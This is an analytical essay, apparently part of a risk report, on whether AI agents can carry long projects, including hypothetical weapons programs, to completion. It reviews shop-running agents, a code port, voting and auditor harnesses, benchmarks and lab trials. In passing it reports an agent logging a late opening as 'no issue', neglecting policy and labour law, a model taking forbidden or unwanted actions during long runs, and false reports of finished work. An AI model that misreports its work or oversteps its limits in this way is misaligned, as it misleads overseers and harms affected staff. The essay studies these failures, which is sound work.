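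According to Anthropic's own account, the agents running the shop "still needed a great deal of human support", only part of which was physical work, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as a business run with "no human input". One employee stopped the agents from agreeing to a contract for onions that a 1958 US law forbids. The people overseeing the project had to take back control after the shopkeeper announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

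Andon Market is a longer test with more recent models. Andon Labs opened the shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000 and the authority to hire. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna let this go on for months, according to *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026). Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to search its memory for existing policies. Staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

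Luna had apparently kept the policy but stopped consulting it. The forgotten orders in Vending-Bench look similar, since those agents had notes too. This is harder to fix than a lack of storage, because an agent has to suspect it has forgotten something before it will check. Newer models did not clearly fix it. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna logged this as "no issue", so an agent relying on that log later would see no sign of a problem.

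After five months, about $60,000 of the budget was left and revenue had reached only about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Many new shops lose money, so the loss alone is weak evidence about the agent. Luna's prediction of a profit within three months is stronger evidence, since the founders thought that unlikely at the time, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April. The etailment report adds that Andon Labs intervened several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless employees monitored compliance themselves.

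The Andon Market run did not collapse, which counts against the idea that agents inevitably fail over months. But staff repeatedly corrected the agent, and it still neglected commitments that a competent manager would have kept. A shop can keep running despite such neglect, but in a program where most steps depend on earlier ones, one forgotten commitment could waste months of work before anyone noticed.

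### Eleven days of programming

The most impressive result comes from software. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that about 64 copies of the model worked in parallel for 11 days and wrote more than a million lines of code. Sumner thought a human team would have needed about a year.

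Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is not independent. But the translated code is in wide use. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic's coding product has run on it since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. A badly broken translation would have been hard to hide.

The port is much weaker evidence that an agent can hold to a plan alone. Sumner, quoted by Willison, says he monitored the work for most of the 11 days, reading the output and getting Claude to change its own loop when something went wrong. The task also required little memory of the plan, because the old code fully recorded what Bun's developers had decided the program should do. Existing tests showed the agents which parts worked. Each copy could probably do its share while knowing little about the rest, so the longest chain of dependent steps was probably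 much shorter than 11 days.

A weapons program would resemble the Bun port if it started from a complete working example and could test each part within minutes. None of the programs described above had either advantage.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a problem that is almost the opposite of decay. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI saw kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests, and began monitoring whole runs for trouble before restoring limited access.

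This supports the view that companies can train agents to keep going, but it doesn't show that the agents keep to the plan. Keeping to a plan includes respecting its constraints, so an agent that gets past an obstacle by doing something forbidden has abandoned part of the plan. OpenAI also warns that tests designed for shorter runs may miss such behaviour. Similarly, an agent's results on day-long tasks may not predict how it would behave over six months.

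### What derailment would do to a program

Chen and colleagues conclude that the evidence suggests long runs either end well or derail badly, rather than getting gradually worse, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment. They cite related work on coding agents in which failures clustered at a particular stage of the run and signs of trouble appeared beforehand.

The evidence that runs either go well or derail comes mainly from the original Vending-Bench, which tested models from early 2025. Newer models may derail less often, and Luna's months of quiet neglect were neither a good run nor a derailed one. But if runs still roughly divide this way, the number of times a group can start again matters a great deal.

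Suppose a program takes six months and an agent has the same chance of derailing each month. A derailed agent does not recover by itself. In the last column, someone notices the derailment by the end of the month and restarts the agent from the records as they stood at the start of that month.

| Chance of derailing in a month | One unattended attempt succeeds | At least one of three succeeds | Average length if someone restarts the agent |
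|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 98% | 6.3 months |
| 10% | 53% | 90% | 6.7 months |
| 20% | 26% | 60% | 7.5 months |
| 40% | 5% | 13% | 10 months |

A company testing agents in simulation can run ten copies and keep the best one. A weapons program can easily repeat its planning but not its physical work, so it is likely to be closer to the second column than the third. The figures in the third column are also too high if attempts tend to fail for the same reason, and METR's results on repeated tasks suggest they might.

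The last column supports the view that people can keep a project going when the agent fails to. Even an agent that derails in 40% of months delays an attentive group by only four months, and people need no expertise to recognise the most dramatic derailments, such as all-night messages about transcendence. But a novice might miss a forgotten constraint or a false report of finished work. The calculation also assumes that the records from the start of the month are sound.

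Published runs of several weeks could settle much of this question if the agents did real work, humans helped only with physical tasks, and the researchers counted every failure and recovery. Researchers would need 29 runs without a derailment to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in ten derails. If each run cost as much in computing as the Bun port, about $165,000, the total would be just under $5 million, which a large AI company could afford.

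Companies that already supervise long runs could publish useful data sooner if they recorded each time a person stepped in and what the agent would probably have done otherwise. If newer models needed steadily fewer interventions per week, and no more in the tenth week than in the first, the case that agents become less reliable over long runs would be very weak. If interventions became more frequent as each run went on, even with the best models, an agent's success over a week would be a poor guide to its performance over six months.

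## Whether checking and division of work can make up for unreliable steps

Companies get dependable results from fallible people by dividing the work and having someone check it. If a harness could do the same with AI agents, a single agent's tendency to forget commitments or derail over several weeks would matter much less. The formula p^n would still apply, but p would be the accuracy of a step after checking, not of one agent's first attempt.

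### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model carry out over a million dependent steps of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. When earlier researchers asked leading models to write out the whole solution at once, the models could solve the puzzle with five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, but almost always failed beyond that.

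Meyerson and colleagues called the model separately for each move. Each call gave the model a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. No call included any earlier moves, so a long record of past moves could not cause errors.

For each move, the harness collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that broke the required format or ran past 750 tokens (words or parts of words), instead of trying to repair them. Rambling is usually a sign of confusion, and answers over about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for short answers. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which does not reason before answering. More advanced models were not much more accurate on single moves and would have cost thousands of dollars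 more.

### How voting removes errors

Suppose an agent gets a step wrong 1% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer when it does, which is the worst case for voting. The harness accepts an answer once it leads by two votes. The first two answers are both right 98.01% of the time (0.99²) and both wrong 0.01% of the time (0.01²). Otherwise, one is right and one is wrong, so they cancel out and the vote starts again. The right answer is 9,801 times as likely to win as the wrong one, and the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.01%.

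More generally, if each answer is right with probability p and the harness requires a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table applies this to an agent with 99% accuracy per step.

| Lead required | Errors per million steps | Chance of 500 correct steps | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10,000 | 0.7% | Almost zero | 1 |
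| 2 | 102 | 95% | Almost zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 99.95% | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 0.01 | Over 99.99% | 99% | 4.08 |

Requiring a lead of two roughly doubles the work, but it makes an agent that would otherwise almost certainly fail a 500-step program almost certain to complete it. A million-step program requires a lead of only four. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total work grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

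These savings depend on dividing the work into very small steps. If each call had to produce 500 moves instead of one, few answers would be entirely correct, and the million-move puzzle would cost over a hundred times as much under the same model.

### Errors that every copy makes

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, so that one wrong answer does not make the next more likely to be wrong. Suppose the agent still errs 1% of the time overall, but half of its errors come from steps on which it gives the same wrong answer every time. Those steps are 0.5% of the total, and voting cannot correct them. A 500-step program has only an 8% chance of containing no such steps (0.995^500). Even if only one error in ten is of this kind, the chance of success is at most 61%.

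Voting can also make errors on a hard step more likely. If an agent gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of getting the step right to 23%.

Shared errors were rare in the puzzle but did occur. One move took 18 rounds to settle, and Meyerson and colleagues saw no reason why a few moves were much harder than the rest. In a version of the harness that kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding long or badly formatted answers helped mainly by removing many of these double errors. Agents probably share more errors on realistic work, as METR's repeated runs of software tasks suggest.

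### What the puzzle had that a research project lacks

Voting works if someone knows how to divide the task into small steps, the errors are mostly independent, and repeating or checking a step takes little time and computing power. The puzzle met all these conditions. The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into moves, and they describe the experiment as a test of carrying out a plan, not of finding one. They also let agents divide a problem themselves and vote on the divisions, and got promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication has well-known methods and exact answers, so this is only a small step towards doing research this way.

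In a research project, nobody can write out all the steps in advance, because the result of one test determines what to do next. Counting votes also becomes difficult, because two agents might propose the same sound plan in different words, or two different plans that would both work. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judgement could also be wrong.

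Repeating physical work takes more time, staff or material. If a test takes three weeks, a vote that requires a lead of three needs at least nine weeks, or three sets of staff and equipment working at once. If each attempt uses up material, a group with enough for ten attempts could not complete such a vote on four steps, which would take at least twelve. The attempts would also share causes of failure, such as unsuitable material or an unpractised worker, as Aum's attempts probably did.

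A group could still have agents vote on decisions that need no physical work, such as how to interpret a failed test. But copies of one model were trained on the same data and have the same gaps, so their agreement may show only that the model is consistent. Voting therefore probably helps most with calculations and routine paperwork, and least with the decisions that determine whether the plan works.

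### Notes that did not help

Most harnesses for practical work rely on notes and reviews rather than votes. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested whether notes make agents more reliable. They gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model tried each task three times with a plain harness and three times with one that let it write notes and showed it those notes on every turn. The models completed 23,392 runs in all.

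With the plain harness, the average success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues scored runs from 0 to 1 by how much of the task the agent completed. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, they found that notes hurt six models and made little difference to the other four. Kimi K2.5's score fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71. But two of the six models lost only 0.03, as did one of the four that the study counts as unaffected, so the evidence of real harm is limited to about four models.

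Each run had a limited number of steps, and taking notes used some of them. The plain harness already showed each model its earlier actions, so the notes largely repeated what it could see. The tasks were too short to test notes where they matter most, in a program whose record is too long for the context window. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its result is good evidence that simply adding a notebook does not make an agent reliable, but weak evidence about better-designed records.

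### Checking every change

A team at Alibaba tried a more elaborate design in August 2026. In the harness that Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, describe, three agents share the work:

- A manager keeps a record of what is done and what remains, and sets one subtask at a time. It has no access to the computer on which the work takes place.
- An executor carries out the subtask, with up to 30 minutes to finish. It sees the current record but not the history of earlier attempts.
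- An auditor inspects the result without being able to change it. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning, and it has to find its own evidence that the subtask is complete.

The manager marks work as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. The cycle can repeat up to 25 times.

| Test | Model | Tasks completed without the new harness | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
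| WeaveBench (114 tasks combining desktop programs and commands) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (108 desktop tasks) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (34 of the same tasks) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The results on WeaveBench and Terminal-Bench are the most convincing, because both versions of the agent used the same model and underlying software. On OSWorld, agents using the new harness could also type commands, while the comparison agents acted only through the screen, so some of the gain may come from better tools. The difference for Opus 4.7, 7 tasks versus 12, could also be luck.

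Ma and colleagues also give examples of better recovery. On one task, the ordinary agent noticed that a window had stopped responding but kept going back to it for more than 400 steps. With the new harness, the manager recorded the failure and later executors collected the missing evidence, which raised the score from 0.59 to 0.92. A long program needs this kind of persistence, in which the system keeps its progress while abandoning an approach that did not work.

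The harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary one on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench, where its audits accounted for 38% of the total.

These results are compatible with the study of notes, in which agents added unchecked notes to a growing history. The Alibaba harness throws away the history and keeps a record that a separate agent has checked. That probably explains some of the difference in results, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

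The auditor normally ran on the same model as the executor, yet it seems to have been a better check than the manager agent in Anthropic's office shop. This is probably partly because the auditor could inspect files and programs, while the shop's manager often had to judge whether a decision was sensible. An auditor in a weapons program could confirm from the files that a calculation exists and uses the recorded figures, but not that the assumption behind it is true.

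Ma and colleagues found smaller gains, and sometimes losses, on short analytical tasks where the difficulty lay in a single step. They note that an audit can detect a wrong answer but cannot give the model an ability it lacks.

### One continuing agent or many fresh ones

Some people who study the economics of agents argue that dividing a long task among fresh agents is worse than leaving it with one. They reason that if the hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next hour of a task, given no failure so far) is highest at the start, an agent that has survived the first few hours is less likely to fail than a fresh one that replaces it.

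Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data using a Weibull distribution, a standard formula that lets the hazard rate change over time. If an agent has a 50% horizon of h hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Estimates of κ are roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people, so the hazard rate seems to fall much faster for people. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had earlier proposed a constant hazard rate for agents, now thinks Hamilton is probably right. If so, agents are less reliable than Ord had assumed on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, which are the tasks that dividing the work creates.

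The table below compares the two approaches on a 160-hour project, using agents with a 40-hour horizon. Each fresh agent does one 16-hour piece. The last two rows assume that checks take no effort and catch every failure, and that failed attempts run to the end.

| Approach | Constant hazard rate (κ = 1) | Falling hazard rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 6% succeed | 16% succeed |
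| Ten fresh agents, one attempt each, no checks | 6% succeed | 3% succeed |
| One agent, repeating the whole project until it succeeds | 2,560 hours of work | 1,000 hours of work |
| Ten fresh agents, repeating each piece until it succeeds | 211 hours of work | 230 hours of work |

The argument is correct when nobody checks the pieces. With reliable checks, fresh agents need less than a quarter of the work that one continuing agent needs, even if the hazard rate falls, because a failure means redoing 16 hours of work instead of 160. This is consistent with the results for the Alibaba harness, which did better with a fresh executor for every subtask than with one continuing session.

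The benefit of dividing the work depends heavily on how good the checks are. Suppose a check that catches nine failures in ten is applied to each of the fresh agents' pieces and to the single agent's finished project. Accepted work is sound about 65% of the time under both approaches, but the fresh agents do about a third as much work as the single agent. If the check catches only half of the failures, the fresh agents' accepted project is sound 14% of the time, compared with 28% for the single agent's. Dividing the work is therefore a poor choice when errors are hard to see, as they often are in the laboratory.

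The premise is also less certain than it looks, because Hamilton's curve comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, not from watching agents partway through one task. The hazard rate could fall simply because some tasks suit an agent and others don't. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of failing each hour on half of its tasks and a 20% chance on the other half. The average hazard rate starts at 10.5%. After ten hours it has fallen to 3%, because most of the unsuitable tasks have already failed, though no individual task has become safer. Replacing the agent after ten hours would then do no harm, but it would if the rate falls because the agent has learned things about the project that its notes leave out.

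Khanal and colleagues provide some direct evidence of early failure. They report that on tasks of more than two hours, 25% of one model's runs ended before it completed the first part. The model failed about a third of those tasks, so most of its failures came early. But the same pattern would appear if the model could not do some tasks at all, which METR's results suggest is common.

Handing work over also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. *Agent Economics*, an analysis of when agents are cheaper than people, estimates that dividing a 24-hour task into four to eight pieces reduces the agent's cost from 4.3 times a human's to between one and two times. But it warns that information is lost at each handover and that some work, including novel research and strategic planning, is hard to divide into independent pieces. Such work would be a large part of running a weapons program.

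### Testing harnesses without automatic checks

All the successes described here involve work on a computer, where another agent or a program can inspect the result at once. To test whether harnesses can make up for unreliable steps more generally, researchers would need long tasks that experts judge only at the end, such as harmless research projects in which the right approach is unknown at the start. They should have the same model attempt these tasks as one continuing agent, as a series of fresh agents without checks, and as a series with an auditor. They should also count the errors the auditor missed, including any it shared with the executor.

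If an improved harness raised the success rate as much as it did on WeaveBench, a trial with about 40 tasks per approach would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a gain as small as the one on Terminal-Bench would take about 540 tasks per approach, which would be very expensive for tasks lasting weeks. A large gain would suggest that an automated auditor can catch many of the errors that human supervisors now catch. If a trial with 40 tasks per approach found no gain, the harness could still offer a modest improvement, but it would be hard to argue that the results on checkable tasks carry over in full.

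## Whether results on software carry over to laboratory work

Almost every success described above happened on a computer, where a program or another agent can check the result within minutes. METR's time horizon has the same bias, because METR (2026) designed its tasks to measure the skills needed for research and software engineering. A weapons program would also involve physical work, whose results arrive slowly and are often hard to interpret. If agents are much worse at this work, a horizon of one week on software could correspond to a day or an hour in the laboratory.

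METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the differences. Several of them would matter even more in a weapons program.

| METR's tasks | Work in a weapons program |
|---|---|
| A program scores the result | People have to interpret a test that may come weeks or months later |
| The agent does not deal with other agents | The agent depends on staff and suppliers, and perhaps on copies of itself |
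| Resources are rarely scarce | Money, material and staff time are all limited |
| Mistakes rarely cost much | One mistake can use up material or spoil weeks of work |

Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, since the translation of Bun shows that skills of this kind carry over to some real software. But Bun came with a large set of automatic tests, so its translation is weak evidence about work that lacks them.

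### What slow and ambiguous feedback costs

Suppose 30% of an agent's designs would work, and a test gives the right verdict 99% of the time, as a good software test might. A design that passes then has a 98% chance of working. If a laboratory test is right only 80% of the time, a design that passes has a 63% chance of working. The design would need to pass three independent laboratory tests in a row to raise that chance to 96%, about the same as after one software test.

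Delay also limits how much an agent can learn from its attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on a computer-scored design problem after reading eight scored reports of earlier attempts. If each laboratory test took three weeks, eight attempts in a row would take 24 weeks, or most of the shortest program considered here.

The way companies train agents is a stronger reason than slow feedback to expect them to do worse than a human team in the laboratory, because slow feedback hurts people too. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This method works poorly when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A company can run a thousand short programming exercises in an afternoon, but a thousand three-week experiments,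 run ten at a time, would take almost six years.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a similar warning about its finding that this progress has sped up. It found acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where training by reward is easiest. It found no comparable acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which uses a setup that recent training has not focused on, but it had too little early data to be sure.

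### Work that calls for judgement

METR's update of November 2026 included tasks that no program could score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged whether the designs would be useful. According to Newsroom America, they considered none of them useful. This task is fairly close to planning an experiment, because a badly designed evaluation can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

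How much the first result means depends on how many designs the staff read. If they read ten, the rate of useful designs could still be as high as one in four. If they read a hundred, the rate would probably be no higher than 3%. It also depends on how often METR's own researchers propose evaluations that their colleagues find useful, which may not be often either.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that understanding why will take much more research. The results fit Anthropic's finding that its Mythos models had poor strategic judgement and rarely produced new approaches. OpenAI found something similar when it asked two leading experts in pandemic science to question GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. The experts concluded that the model struggles to combine known ideas into creative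 or novel threats (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge, so a skilled user might have got more from the model.

None of these tasks involved physical work, and judging an argument is very different from interpreting a failed experiment. But the models already do badly on these tasks, which are done on a computer and have no automatic score. If the lack of a score is the cause, models should also do badly at laboratory work, which lacks one too.

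### Two hours or a work week

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is already visible inside the AI companies. He compares the length of task that benchmarks imply agents can complete with data from OpenAI and Google on how often agents succeed at the everyday tasks of the companies' researchers. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

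Naam says that estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one, so they would put the 80% horizon between six and nine hours. He also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

The rates that OpenAI published in November allow a rough check. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve of the kind METR uses to the middle of each range gives the following horizons.

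| OpenAI's research tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% matches Naam's more closely than the method justifies, because the figure comes from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the two ranges and leaves out his allowance for bad tasks and tools. The 50% horizon is about one-eighteenth of the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Naam seems to be right on the main point, that agents do far worse on the ordinary work of an AI company than on METR's tasks.

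Naam's claim about growth is less well supported. The 80% horizon barely increased, and at that pace it would take about a year and a half to double. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. Two points per curve are too few to settle the matter, and Naam used a different period. Anyone who relies on the 80% figures should at least explain why the 50% horizon grew so much faster.

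This is probably partly because the success of OpenAI's agents depends heavily on the kind of work. Their success rate was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% on launching them, and 25% on writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. For broader types of work between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

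A mixture like this can make the 80% horizon very short. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of short tasks in three-quarters of its work and 25% in the rest. It succeeds at 74% of short tasks overall, so it has no 80% horizon, even if it can work for weeks on the tasks it is good at. A short 80% horizon may therefore reflect weakness in some kinds of work more than a rapid drop in reliability as tasks get longer. That is hardly better for an agent running a whole program, which would also need the work the agent is bad at.

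### How much of the gap is real

METR's horizons and OpenAI's figures measure task time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, while tasks at OpenAI normally go to people who already know the code. Naam accepts that an expert might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than METR's testers. At the full factor of ten, the gap at 50% success would shrink from 18 times to less than two, and the gap at 80% would shrink from Naam's 33 times to about three.

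He replies that the gaps he found are larger than tenfold, which is true of the 80% figures and the unadjusted 50% figures. But tenfold is the upper end of the estimate, and nobody has had METR's testers and OpenAI's researchers attempt the same tasks. The tasks OpenAI counts may also get harder over time, because researchers are likely to hand over more difficult work of the same length as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. On the other hand, researchers probably avoid giving agents work they expect the agents to fail at, which would make the agents look better than they are.

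METR had already moved partway towards Naam's position. Besides adding the judgement tasks, it warned in its study of Anthropic that the company's index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. An individual who works faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

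Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a metric similar to the one that showed Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI also published richer data than METR could. OpenAI's result supports Naam's doubts about acceleration, although the two companies' progress might simply have differed that year.

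OpenAI's data are better evidence about the danger from an agent working alone than about the danger from a team that uses agents. In October, agents needed help or failed on 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 65% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. TechRadar adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people much effort to correct. Yet when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Agents that fail or need help about half the time are evidently still very useful to people who can recognise the failures.

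OpenAI's researchers are also experts doing computer work with some of the best tools available, so their success rates are probably closer to the best a weapons program could expect than to the average, at least for open-ended research.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence from physical work comes from a trial by Active Site, a research group that tests how AI affects laboratory skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues describe it as the largest public randomised trial on whether language models help novices with biology that has both harmless and harmful uses. Models had already outperformed experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting such work, and the trial tested whether they would also help novices in the laboratory.

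Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Independent judges assessed the results, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group.

Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without. Because these numbers are so small, the true effect of the models could have been anything from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to nearly tripling it.

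Individual tasks were more informative than the whole sequence, because about half the participants succeeded at them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that so few people completed the whole sequence that one or two lucky participants could change the result. With about 76 people per group, the trial had roughly a 70% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% on a single task. It would have needed about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6% to 12%.

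When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62. A gain of 1.4 times on each of three independent tasks would compound to 2.7 times over the whole sequence. The completion rates show no sign of a gain that large, but they barely rule it out.

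The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about current models, because the time horizon on software tasks has grown about elevenfold since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The trial also measured people learning from a model over a short period, not an agent running a project. Active Site thinks the compressed schedule probably contributed to the low success rates in both groups.

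### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

A later analysis suggests that the novices failed partly because the models gave them incorrect advice, and not only because they lacked tacit knowledge, as Aum's lead biologist did. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, studied transcripts of the participants' conversations and found that such errors were frequent, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

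This matters for how long the trial's result will hold. Suppose a novice succeeds at a task only if the advice is right and they carry it out correctly. The two rows below fit the completion rate equally well, but they imply very different effects from better models.

| Advice is right | Novice can carry out right advice | Completes all three tasks | Completes all three with perfect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
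| 60% | 65% | 6% | 27% |
| 90% | 43% | 6% | 8% |

If the first row is closer to the truth, better models could raise the completion rate more than fourfold without any improvement in the novices' manual skills, but if the second is closer, even perfect advice would change little. The transcript analysis is a reason to lean towards the first row, and so to trust the old result less as models improve. But a wrong answer in a transcript may not have caused a failure, because the novice might have ignored it, corrected it or already failed for another reason.

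Incorrect advice is also hard to find afterwards. In a post on lessons from running the trial, METR (2026) asks how researchers can find a model's errors in hundreds of pages. If specialists with the full record and plenty of time find this laborious, a novice in the middle of an experiment will miss a lot. Better models may not entirely solve this problem, since Mythos 5 still stated guesses as facts.

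### A simulated laboratory

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 came closer to having an agent run its own laboratory project. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, gave the model a simulated project that would take several weeks of real laboratory work, and nobody steered the model once a run started. It had to alter three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones, then design a two-stage assessment to check its first findings. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Turner, the model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, interpret the data and recover from its own mistakes.

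That last condition makes the test unusually relevant to persistence, because the model had to notice a problem and decide what to do about it without help. People steered the model in Anthropic's exercises and did all the work in the Active Site trial.

Turner's summary describes the test's design but gives no score. Even a score would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for what would be concerning. The test is evidence that AI laboratories now consider it worth evaluating their models on unattended, multi-week projects, but not that GPT-6.2 Astra can complete one.

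Even a high score would leave several doubts. A simulation can produce only the failures its designers thought to include, and the failures that ruin real projects are often unexpected. Simulated samples follow the programmed rules, and the simulation probably skips the waiting, as Vending-Bench does. Sequitur also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility with several sources of support for the model. A covert group would be unlikely to have such a facility and would have to rely on people of varying skill.

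A low score would be more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot finish the project when the equipment always works and the facility has everything it needs would probably do worse in a real laboratory.

OpenAI also ran a smaller test relevant to slow feedback, called Bio-Probe. The model had to predict whether experiments would support various hypotheses, and its predictions were checked against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. An agent that could do this well would need fewer experiments and so spend less time waiting for results. But with only 21 results, a model would need at least 15 correct predictions to do convincingly better than tossing a coin, if half the hypotheses had turned out to be right.

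### Robots and scores

Agents have also directed real laboratories on harmless work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and set it to find a cheaper way to produce a protein. The model designed a batch of experiments, robots ran them, and the model used the measurements to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, it had reduced the cost by about 40%.

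GPT-5 made progress in a physical laboratory even though it was well behind the best models of late 2026. This counts against the simplest version of the doubt, that agents trained on software can't make such progress at all. But the project was much like programming. Machines measured every reaction in the same way, a failed reaction cost little, and the model could try thousands at once. People had chosen the goal, built the laboratory and decided what to measure.

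The important difference may therefore be whether a machine can score the work, rather than whether it is done on a computer or in a laboratory. Naam's data from OpenAI concern computer work that often lacks a clear score, and agents do much worse on it than on METR's tasks. GPT-5's work with Ginkgo was physical but had a clear score, and it went well. If so, agents would improve soonest at the parts of laboratory work that companies can automate and measure, where the methods that have worked for software should carry over. They would improve more slowly at deciding what to attempt and at finding out why a one-off experiment failed.

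A weapons program would need both kinds of work. An automated laboratory might help with the first, but few groups could build one, and a group that rented time in someone else's would have to let the owner see its experiments. Aum avoided even ordinary suppliers, so it would have been very unlikely to take that risk.

### Unattended projects with current models

The dispute would be much easier to settle if researchers had current models run harmless laboratory projects for several weeks without help. The projects should require several rounds of experiments and include some failures that the agent has to diagnose. Robots could do the physical work in some projects. In others, trained technicians could follow the agent's instructions exactly, without offering advice, which would test the agent's decisions separately from its ability to do the physical work.

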